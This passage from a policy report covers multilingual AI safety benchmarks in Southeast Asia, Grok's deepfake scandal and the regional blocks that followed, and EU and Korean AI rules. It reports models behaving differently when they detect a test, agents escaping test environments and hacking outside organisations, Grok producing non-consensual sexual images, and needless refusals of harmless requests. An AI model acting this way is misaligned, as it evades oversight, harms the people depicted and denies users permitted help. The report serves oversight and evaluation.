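On general requests, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored within half a point of their English results in the regional languages, and Gemma 3 scored slightly better in the regional languages than in English. Local topics lowered the scores of all seven models even in English, so part of the problem is limited knowledge of the region. Asking about these topics in a regional language lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about another five points each.

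The local-topic gaps need some caution because part of each gap could come from a difference between judges. Tasawong and colleagues used PolyGuard, a safeguard model, to score the English replies and Gemma 3 27B to score the regional ones. Gemma 3 also scored its own replies and those of the SEA-LION model built from it.

The same table in the paper lists how often each model responded instead of refusing. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller SEA-LION model are identical to the decimal. Three different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so this is probably a copying error, and the figures cannot be used to tell whether the safer models also refused more harmless requests.

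Averages also hide differences between languages. When Tasawong and colleagues used a small version of Gemma 3 to filter harmful requests from harmless ones, it scored 89.5 out of 100 in English. It scored between 87.8 and 88.6 in Thai, Indonesian, Filipino, Vietnamese and Malay, but 84.6 in Tamil and 81.8 in Burmese. Across all the filters they tested, Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

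*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful requests in Thai. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, several Llama and Gemma models, and models that Thai and regional teams had adapted. The commercial models were generally the safest, although SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a small regional model, came close. Larger models were safer than smaller ones in the same family. Requests rooted in Thai culture got harmful answers more often than general requests did.

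The benchmark has no harmless requests, so a model could do well by refusing almost everything. It may also make Typhoon2 look safer than it is. Typhoon2 is a family of Thai models from SCB 10X, where one of the benchmark's authors worked during the study. About 19 per cent of the requests come from a dataset that SCB 10X had already used to make Typhoon2 safer, so those models had seen some of the questions. Even so, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 19.47 per cent of requests in the Thai social and cultural harms category, according to the *ThaiSafetyBench Leaderboard* from SCB DataX, SCBX R&D and SCB 10X. The leaderboard's overall figure for that model, 10.99 per cent, is lower than its figure for every category. An ordinary average can't be lower than all the figures it combines, so the overall figure is best ignored.

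*IndoSafety* (2025) tests model safety in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. People often write to chatbots in slang or a home language, which a test in formal Indonesian alone would miss. Native speakers checked the test requests, which cover subjects such as separatism, religious tension and supernatural claims. *IndoSafety* found unsafe answers from SahabatAI, a model made for Indonesian users. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) introduced a similar dataset for Singapore's less widely supported languages.

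AI Singapore also runs SEA-HELM, a broader test of how well models handle regional languages. Safety is one of its five parts, but that part mostly measures whether a model can recognise toxic text. A model can be good at this and still write something harmful when asked.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Some newer models have nearly closed the safety gap between English and regional languages on translated requests about common harms. Gemma 2 9B was 4.1 points less safe in regional languages than in English, while Gemma 3 27B had no such gap, though it is also three times the size. Meta made less progress. The gap on general requests narrowed from 7.3 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 5.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, while the gap on local topics stayed above 12 points.

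Older and smaller models remain in use because they are free and run on cheap hardware. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, with 75 harmful requests in each language. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and five (6.7 per cent) in Tagalog, the basis of Filipino. With so few failures, the true Tagalog rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 per cent. Across Tagalog and four languages from outside the region, the model gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests, which is firmer evidence that it is less safe in these languages than in English.

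*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found that several open models gave harmful answers to translated requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. However, the Llama model in the same study was most vulnerable in English. Because the effect of language varies by model, a deployer has to look up or measure the result for its own model.

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, are the newest commercial models in these benchmarks, and their developers have since replaced them. The newer versions may well be safer in Thai or Vietnamese, but nobody has published a comparable result for them. Regional researchers seem to need at least several months to test a model and write up the results, and by then many users have moved on to a newer one.

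### From a failure rate to a number of people

In a widely used chatbot, a gap of two percentage points between languages can lead to thousands more harmful answers a year. Suppose a chatbot receives 2 million messages a day in Thai, and one in 1,000 asks for something harmful. If the model gives a harmful answer to 3 per cent of those 2,000 requests, compared with 1 per cent in English, its Thai users get 60 harmful answers a day instead of 20, or 14,600 more a year.

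The result depends heavily on how often people ask for harmful things. If only one message in 10,000 is a harmful request, the gap adds 1,460 harmful answers a year. Developers and deployers can estimate this frequency from their logs but rarely publish it, so outsiders who know the failure rate still cannot work out the harm. People who want harmful help may also learn which language works best and switch to it.

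Needless refusals can affect far more people than harmful answers, because nearly all messages are harmless. One of the three models in *Low-Resource Safety Failures* refused 0.4 per cent of harmless requests in English and 1.2 per cent in Thai. At 2 million messages a day, that difference would mean about 16,000 more needless refusals. The real number would probably be lower if the harmless requests in the test were harder to judge than everyday ones, as they often are. Still, a developer that prevents the 40 extra harmful answers by making the model refuse more requests in Thai could easily leave its users worse off.

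### Problems with translations and judges

A small translation error can change what a test measures. In the joint exercise, one English request was to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a word that means "copy". The Malay request was more innocent, so a more helpful reply to it did not show that the model was less safe in Malay. Researchers sometimes check a translation by having software translate it back into English and measuring how similar the result is to the original. This would catch a garbled sentence, but a single softened verb might barely change the similarity score.

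Automated judges are a bigger problem. Vij and colleagues' AI judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, and Malay was not among the six. The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often approved such replies because of the warning. In Malay it also failed to detect invented facts.

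Agents were even harder to judge. In the joint agent test, the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the annotators in Mandarin. Pass rates often differed between languages by less than these disagreement rates, so Seah and colleagues were right to base theirs on human judgments.

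The main benchmarks rely more on automated judges. For the general requests in the table above, the judge was LlamaGuard-3 8B, Meta's model for detecting harmful content. In a separate check against human labels, Tasawong and colleagues found that it labelled as safe about 41 per cent of the harmful replies to harmful requests. The safe-reply rates in the table are therefore probably too high. LlamaGuard-3 was also less accurate in the regional languages than in English, so the true gap between them could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

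Ukarapol and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and the two ranked the 24 models almost identically. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on which of the two is used, but weaker evidence that it is right, because both could make the same mistakes with Thai slang. Having Thai speakers score a few hundred replies would resolve much of this doubt.

### Who decides what is harmful locally

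The evidence is mixed on whether local content makes models less safe. In *ThaiSafetyBench*, models gave more harmful answers to Thai cultural requests than to general ones. But when *How I Aligned Your Model* swapped a local name or place into otherwise unchanged requests, most models gave harmful answers less often in most languages. Both findings can be true, because swapping a name leaves the harmful intent as obvious as before, whereas many of the Thai requests concern matters that an outsider would not recognise as harmful.

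The filters that Tasawong and colleagues tested show the same pattern. They performed well on requests that mentioned local festivals or public figures, as long as the intent was clear. When the harm depended on knowing a local taboo, their scores were about 36 points lower than on general requests. The drop was almost the same in English as in the regional languages, so better translation would do little to reduce it.

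Local people do not always agree on what is harmful. The annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* disagreed more about cultural content than about general content. For example, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. *SEA-SafeguardBench* added a "sensitive" label for such cases, and it applied to a large share of the requests about local taboos. Existing filters can only answer safe or harmful, and they tended to choose one confidently.

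*ThaiSafetyBench* has a harm category for content that risks "offending or destabilizing reverence" for the monarchy. The public version omits the 65 requests in this category to comply with Thai regulations. A model that refuses to discuss the monarchy would score well in the category, and a Thai company might need such a model to stay within the law. A reader elsewhere could reasonably regard the same refusal as censorship. Any government or regional body that adopts a benchmark like this as a standard would also adopt its list of harms.

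### Tests without the deployer's safeguards

Most of these tests send requests straight to a model, without the instructions and filters that a deployer adds, so people using a deployed product may see fewer harmful answers than the benchmarks suggest. Tasawong and colleagues found that putting a filter, LlamaGuard-3, in front of Llama 3.1 70B raised the share of safe replies from 85.4 to 95.0 per cent but reduced the share of requests that got a response from 81.5 to 61.6 per cent. Some of that reduction is desirable because many of the requests were harmful. Warning the model about suspicious requests instead of blocking them produced 91.4 per cent safe replies and a response rate of 69.0 per cent.

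Moderation filters are also weaker in the region's languages. OpenAI's moderation service scored 88.0 out of 100 at separating harmful from harmless general requests in English and 78.3 in the regional languages. Microsoft's fell from 80.0 to 74.5 and Google's from 79.1 to 72.5. A Thai company that buys one of these filters to make up for a weak model may get less protection than advertised if the sales material reports English results.

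Tests can also understate harmful behavior, because a model may behave better in a test than in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Seah and colleagues saw signs of this in their exercise, where some agents stated that they were in a simulation but still carried out the harmful task.

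### Whether developers act on the results

A benchmark can show that a model needs fixing in Burmese. Evidence that a guide or a test led to any later fix would have to include at least a statement from the developer that it had acted on one of them, and preferably a second test with the same requests and judge.

The clearest response so far came from researchers. Two months after *SEA-SafeguardBench* appeared, members of the same team released *SEA-Guard* (2026), a family of filters for eight languages that scored better than earlier filters on cultural safety. They left out Khmer and Lao because no benchmark existed to test the filters in those languages. There is no public evidence that widely used chatbots have adopted the filters. *IndoSafety* also published training examples, used them to retrain a model, and compared the model's answers before and after.

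Singapore's IMDA planned to turn the data from the first challenge into benchmarks for cultural bias. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, says the government is actively pursuing the areas for further work identified in the exercise. After the second challenge, IMDA advised developers and deployers to adjust and test their applications separately for each language, involve native speakers and run the same test several times. This goes further than most regional advice because an outsider could check whether a company had followed it.

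None of Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Google or Mistral is known to have said publicly that it changed a model because of these exercises, though they may have done so without announcing it. Google and AI Singapore supported the 2026 challenge and could learn from it directly. The joint tests make any change harder to trace because they do not match scores to named models.

SEA-LION's safety gap between English and regional languages shrank from version 3 to version 4, but the 2024 challenge may not be the reason. On local topics, AI Singapore's 9-billion-parameter version 3, from the same line as the one in the challenge, was 7.4 points less safe in regional languages than in English. For version 4 the gap was 4.3 points. AI Singapore built version 4 on the newer and larger Gemma 3, which has a gap of 4.2 points without any regional training, so Google's improvements could account for all of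 the reduction.

ASEAN is even less directly connected to this work. Its 2025 Guide proposed shared benchmarks for the region's languages, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* is close to what it described, but the paper acknowledges funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation, not ASEAN. Representatives of ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance observed the 2026 challenge, which suggests interest but does not show that regional guidance led to the challenge.

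Repeating the tests regularly would make them more useful to governments. If the ASEAN AI Safety Network hosted them, it could run the same requests through each major model when it comes out, have native speakers check a sample of the scores, and publish the results by language and model version. It could also ask developers what they changed and publish their answers.

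## What happened when governments acted against deployed AI services

Governments can put more pressure on a developer than researchers can, because they can block access to its services. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children without consent. By 1 February, all three had restored access or begun to, after xAI promised better safeguards. These are the clearest known cases of Southeast Asian governments trying to change how a deployed AI system behaves. Grok did change in January, but it is much harder to establish that the blocks caused the change or that the change was enough.

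### How Grok's image tool failed

People can use Grok on X, the social network Musk also controls, or through its own website and app. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post someone's photo with a short instruction and have Grok undress the person or put them in a sexual pose. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. It also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

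Grok did not reliably refuse to edit photos even when the person in them had objected. *S'pore in talks with X* (Koh, 2026) describes a British television presenter who told Grok publicly on 8 January that it did not have her consent to edit her photos. Grok turned down some later requests but altered a few pictures after a stranger claimed to have her permission.

### Three governments block Grok

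Indonesia's communications ministry acted first, on Saturday 10 January. It initially found that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornography based on real photos of Indonesian residents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The ministry also summoned X to explain the harm and present technical measures to prevent it (ANTARA, 2026). It relied on the 2020 regulation that requires online services to register. Under Article 9, services must not contain or facilitate prohibited content, and the ministry can have access cut off to services that break this rule, according to Legal Literacy, an Indonesian legal news site.

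On 1 February the ministry began restoring access on conditions. X had sent the minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and incident response protocols. ANTARA reports that Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of supervising online services, called this "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and warned that the ministry could block Grok again. Neither side is known to have published the letter, and outsiders cannot check whether X kept its promises without knowing which features it restricted.

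The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January before restricting access to Grok on 11 January. X replied on 7 and 9 January, relying mainly on users to report bad images, according to MCMC's statement in The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026). MCMC judged this insufficient because it did not address the risks in the tool's design and operation. This is the best safety reasoning in the three cases, because users can report an image only after it has been made and seen, whereas a safeguard in the tool can stop people from making it.

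MCMC sent X further guidance on 16 January, and the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, met X's representatives on 21 January. The next day Fahmi told Parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to make sexually explicit images, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). MCMC lifted the restriction on 23 January, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Sun Malaysia noted that MCMC did not specify what measures X had taken. MCMC had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, but the outcome is unclear.

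The Philippines announced its ban on Grok on 15 January. The next day, the Department of Information and Communications Technology formally asked the telecommunications regulator to block Grok within 24 hours. It invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). That legal basis was open to challenge because the Supreme Court had struck down the Act's blocking clause in 2014, although a later law against online child sexual abuse also provides for blocking. The department lifted the ban on 21 January, after five days, which left little time for a court challenge.

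Renato Paraiso, who heads the Philippines' cybercrime centre, told reporters that people could still reach Grok through X after the country's block, because the government can only block websites (The Edge Singapore). The scandal had grown out of images that people made and shared on X. To close that route, the government would have had to block all of X, which most of its users visit for other reasons.

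Singapore did not block Grok or X. X is a designated service under Singapore's Code of Practice for Online Safety, which requires it to curb harmful content on its platform. On 20 January, IMDA confirmed that it was discussing the images with X and said X had already taken measures, including stopping Grok from producing them.

### What the United Kingdom and the European Union did

The British and European regulators opened formal investigations instead of blocking Grok.

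| Government | Power used | Main step in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2020 regulation on private online services | Block, 10 January | Conditional return from 1 February |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Block, 11 January | Access restored 23 January |
| Philippines | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 | Block order, 16 January | Ban lifted 21 January |
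| Singapore | Code of Practice for Online Safety | Talks with X, confirmed 20 January | No block |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation, 12 January | Open, with no findings by mid-October |
| European Union | Digital Services Act | Investigation, 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected people from it. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Before making a final decision, Ofcom must issue provisional findings and let X respond. It had not reached that stage when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October.

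In the British investigation, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI, which built Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom can therefore pursue X for the images that spread there but has less power over the standalone chatbot. The Philippines had the opposite problem, since it could block Grok's website but could not remove Grok from X.

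In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had found that accounts without an age check could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to keep from children, and X fixed this immediately. The fix improved safety and showed that an open investigation can produce changes before any fine. But Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

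The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to look for such risks and act on them. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

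Like the EU's rules, ASEAN's voluntary template relies on companies to assess themselves. But in the EU, X may have broken the law by leaving Grok out of its assessment, and the European Commission can punish it for that. The EU's new ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones it had.

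Malaysia imposed a block eight days after its first notice and restored access twelve days later. The European investigations have taken most of a year without a decision. Some of that time is useful because the company can answer the evidence against it, and other developers would learn from a reasoned decision what the law requires of an image tool. The Southeast Asian blocks ended with short press statements, so a start-up building a similar tool in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur would learn little from them about which safeguards are good enough.

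### Whether Grok became safer, and where

On 14 January, X announced the main change, which applied worldwide. It had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. Koh reports that this applied to all users, including paying subscribers. An earlier measure had only limited image generation to subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool without changing the tool itself.

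Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days before, and their blocks may have contributed to the decision. But by then Ofcom had also opened its investigation, California was starting one, and X was facing criticism in many countries. The Philippine ban cannot have prompted the announcement, because it came hours later, according to Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*.

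Singapore's users got the same change without a block. The blocks may have been unnecessary, or Singapore may have benefited from pressure from its neighbours. X has not explained how much weight it gave to each government, so the public record does not show which.

Other changes seem to have been local. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes the Philippine cybercrime centre's announcement that Grok's platform would "no longer use any content manipulation". Taken literally, this would rule out even harmless photo edits. A report carried by LexisNexis describes a narrower promise, to modify Grok for the local market and exclude all pornographic content. Two days after the ban ended, the department mentioned only stricter moderation and tighter limits on requests involving real people, according to the Daily Tribune (2026).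 These accounts differ substantially, and it is unclear which one describes the version released in the Philippines.

Country-by-country limits also do not fully protect the people in the photos, because they depend on where the user is. If Grok refused to undress people for users in Malaysia but did so elsewhere, a Malaysian student's classmates could not use it against her from within the country, but a stranger abroad could, and could then post the image where people in Malaysia would see it.

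Malaysia restored access because X confirmed that it had put the safeguards in place, and the regulator promised to keep monitoring them. Indonesia accepted a written plan and promised to verify it later. Philippine officials carried out a technical assessment, but accounts differ on when. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) places it before the ban ended, so officials may have tested the repaired tool. The Daily Tribune places it before the ban began, which would mean they tested only the faulty one. None of the three governments is known to have published test results.

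In February, Ofcom announced that researchers would audit X and Grok using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. Its October update did not report the audit's findings on sexualised images.

There is also some evidence that the problem continued. In June, five months after the company's pledges, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. The images may have been made before January, in which case the company had failed to remove them but its new safeguards might still have been working. If people made them later, the safeguards had failed. Either way, the company had not done what it had seemed to promise for the women in the images.

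X probably made it harder to misuse the Grok account that had caused most of the outcry. Finding out whether Grok as a whole became safe would take repeated tests of its website, its app and its service on X, using the same requests from several countries.

### Old powers, separate decisions and no ASEAN guide

None of the powers in the table was specific to AI. Indonesia's regulation also covers hotel booking sites, and the Philippine Act predates the first popular chatbots by ten years. This supports the argument, often made by Singapore's ministers, that governments can act against harms that are already illegal without waiting for an AI law. But sexual images of children are the easiest possible case, and bad medical advice from a chatbot may not break any existing rule as clearly.

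Officials did not mention ASEAN's guides in their statements about the blocks. The 2025 Guide covers deepfakes, but it gives ministries no standard for judging whether a service has been fixed. When Fahmi defended the restriction in Parliament, he cited Malaysia's communications and online safety laws and the Rukun Negara, the country's national principles. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, names a regional text that would have been relevant, ASEAN's declaration on protecting children from online exploitation and abuse, but it is about children, not AI.

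The governments probably watched one another. Malaysia acted a day after Indonesia, and Fahmi mentioned both the Indonesian and the Philippine measures. But there is no public sign that they agreed on demands or shared test results. They negotiated with X or xAI separately, obtained different promises and restored access on different dates. ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi that January, but no joint measure on Grok is known to have resulted.

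Coordination could have helped with little extra effort. The three countries, which together have well over 400 million people, could have issued one list of requirements, had one team test the repaired tool and reopened access together. Instead, X satisfied the Philippines in five days while Indonesia was still waiting for a letter. Trajano warns that uncoordinated decisions leave people least protected where safeguards are weakest, and wants shared expectations such as risk assessments, safer design for image tools and fast removal of harmful content.

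### The letters to ChatGPT and others, and the quieter countries

In November 2025, two months before the Grok block, Indonesia used the same 2020 regulation to enforce a registration requirement. The communications ministry sent letters to 25 online services that had not registered, reportedly including ChatGPT. The services risked being blocked, as PayPal and Steam had been.

The letters concerned paperwork, and the ministry did not accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous answers. The ministry is not known to have blocked ChatGPT over the matter. If it had, Indonesians would have lost a service that many use for study and work, for a reason unrelated to safety.

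Registration is indirectly useful. X was already registered in January 2026, so the ministry had a company to summon and obligations to enforce. The operator of an unregistered chatbot might have ignored the summons. But the ministry now threatens blocking both for failing to register and for the sexual abuse of children, so a company that receives one of these letters cannot tell from the sanction how seriously officials take the problem.

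Less is publicly known about government action elsewhere in the region. Vietnam's AI law took effect after the Grok affair, and no order under it has become public. Thailand is not known to have ordered a developer to change how an AI system behaves. Singapore's nearest equivalent to such an order is its exchange with X about Grok, which became public only because the Straits Times asked. Officials may well have had similar conversations about other products that no newspaper asked about.

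### How much leverage blocking gives

Advocates of early action see the January blocks as evidence that middle-income countries can make demands of a powerful American company. Events in Malaysia partly support this view. Before the block, X answered formal notices by pointing to its reporting tools. Ten days after the block, its representatives met the minister to discuss preventive measures. In the Philippines, xAI replied to a journalist's question about the ban with the words "Legacy Media Lies", yet it contacted the cybercrime centre within days. Access to a large market seems to have mattered more to the company than press coverage did.

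Blocking may also be the only tool that works at that speed. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) cites experts who said government action was probably inevitable because deepfakes had become so easy to make. A fine two years later would not help a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her this week. A block, even one that some users can get around, at least makes it harder to produce more such images.

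However, blocking Grok stops a student from using it to translate a paragraph as well as a man from using it to digitally undress a colleague. The block is also less effective against the man, who has more reason to get around it, through X or with software that disguises his location. Trajano makes the related point that bans can push harmful content into places with even less oversight.

The leverage a government gains from blocking a service also depends on the size of the country's market. xAI has much to lose from a block in Indonesia, but it would lose very little from one in Laos and might not notice it. Blocking is also reactive, since the images were already circulating by the time Indonesia acted, and restoring the safeguards did not remove them.

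The most worrying objection is that governments could abuse these powers for political ends. ANTARA describes Indonesia's regulation as giving broad authority over services that fail to moderate "prohibited content", which includes much more than pornography. Malaysia's section 233, which MCMC cited in its notices, covers some false and offensive content as well as obscenity, and the authorities have used it to investigate critics of the government. A minister could threaten to block a chatbot for an accurate answer about corruption as quickly as for a sexual image, and the company might find it cheaper to make the chatbot refuse such questions.

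There is little reason to suspect this motive in the Grok cases. The harm was obvious, Britain and the EU were investigating the same product, and Trajano points out that other religious and conservative societies did not block it. Trajano attributes the quick response partly to experience, since all three governments had already blocked sites for pornography, gambling or illegal sales. But that experience would also make it easy to block an AI service for worse reasons. Abuse would be harder if governments published the evidence, the required fix and the test for restoring access, because an official would have to write down what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. None of the three governments published all of these in January.

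### The harms that nobody acts on

Grok was an unusually visible case. People shared many of the pictures publicly on X, some of the victims were famous, and the international press covered the story before any regulator acted. Other harms are harder to notice. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to stop eating does so in a private conversation, and when a loan tool wrongly rejects market traders, each trader sees only their own polite refusal.

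A handful of government actions is almost no evidence of how often harm goes unanswered. Suppose regulators in the region publicly intervene against three AI services in a year. They would have dealt with three-quarters of the services that caused serious harm if there were four, but only 1.5 per cent if there were 200, and the news coverage would look the same in both cases.

Complaints are an incomplete record of harm, because a woman whose colleagues share a fake picture of her in a private chat may never find out that it exists. When Fahmi spoke in Parliament, eleven days into the restriction, Malaysia's regulator had recorded 17 reports and complaints about Grok. These included social media posts that tagged the authorities and a report the regulator had filed itself.

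## How binding regimes elsewhere compare

A law can make companies look for hidden harms and report them, so that regulators need not wait for complaints or a scandal. The EU, South Korea and China all have binding AI rules that do some of this. But as of early December 2026, the EU's duties for systems like the imaginary bank's loan tool would not take effect for another year, and South Korea was not yet imposing fines. China already checks many chatbots before release, but much of that checking is for political content.

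| Rules | Before release | During use | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | Developer manages risks, tests the system and completes a conformity assessment | Developer monitors the system; deployer keeps logs and oversees it | Developer reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Developer evaluates the model, including by attacking it, and reduces serious risks | Developer keeps assessing risks and protects the model from theft | Developer reports serious incidents "without undue delay" |
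| South Korea, "high-impact" systems | Company checks whether the system is high-impact and plans how to manage its risks | Company provides human oversight, explanations and protection for users | No general duty to report |
| China, public generative AI services | Company assesses the service's security and registers it | Company labels output, filters content and handles complaints | Company removes illegal content, corrects the model and reports to the authorities |

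### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone systems.

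In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers say that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the European Commission which office would be the contact point for supervising AI products.

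The EU is also more lenient than Vietnam toward systems already in use. Vietnam gives older systems a grace period, after which they must comply. In the EU, the high-risk duties will apply to existing systems only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that launches a loan tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without a conformity assessment, unless its design changes significantly.

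Once the rules apply, the developer of a loan tool can do its own conformity assessment. The bank will have to assess how the tool affects people's rights and notify the authority of the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for the rights assessment until 15 January 2027. Fines for breaking most high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

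The EU's bans on certain AI practices already apply, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks it by releasing a tool made for that purpose, or a general image tool that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without adequate safeguards. A regulator can test a tool by prompting it, so the ban should be easier to enforce than a general duty to be fair.

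### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also meet the requirements in the second row of the table. The EU presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

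A voluntary code of practice describes in much more detail how developers can meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign it but still has to comply with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet written a formal European standard for these models. The EU's most detailed instructions therefore apply only to companies that agreed to follow them.

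The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. Rules on how it gets access to a model and appoints independent experts followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

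### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

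The hardest case so far for the EU's rules concerns models that escaped from tests. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since, Uuk reports.

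Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the office may be able to ask about the escapes but not penalize anyone for them. This matters outside Europe too, because an agent that escapes from a test can attack a computer anywhere.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. As of early December, it was not known to have done any of these things under the general-purpose rules, and it had announced no fines and published no test results. The EU has applied the duty to answer questions, but so far it has only threatened to use its powers to fine and recall.

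The office may also lack the staff to do much more. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Campaigners quoted by Uuk want the EU to hire people who can verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

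### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The Act classes systems as high-impact if they could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields, including healthcare, hiring and loan screening. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The threshold for these models is 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's, so fewer models reach it. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

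South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. It applies to companies that fail to tell users that they use AI, fail to appoint a representative, or disobey an order to correct or stop a violation. A company that never wrote a risk plan would be fined only if it ignored an order to fix the violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest.

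Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about whether Korea makes developers test their models. They say in their abstract that only the EU has a binding duty of this kind, but they later count Article 30 of the Korean Act as another. Under that article, companies need only *try* to have high-impact systems verified or certified in advance, so the abstract is more accurate.

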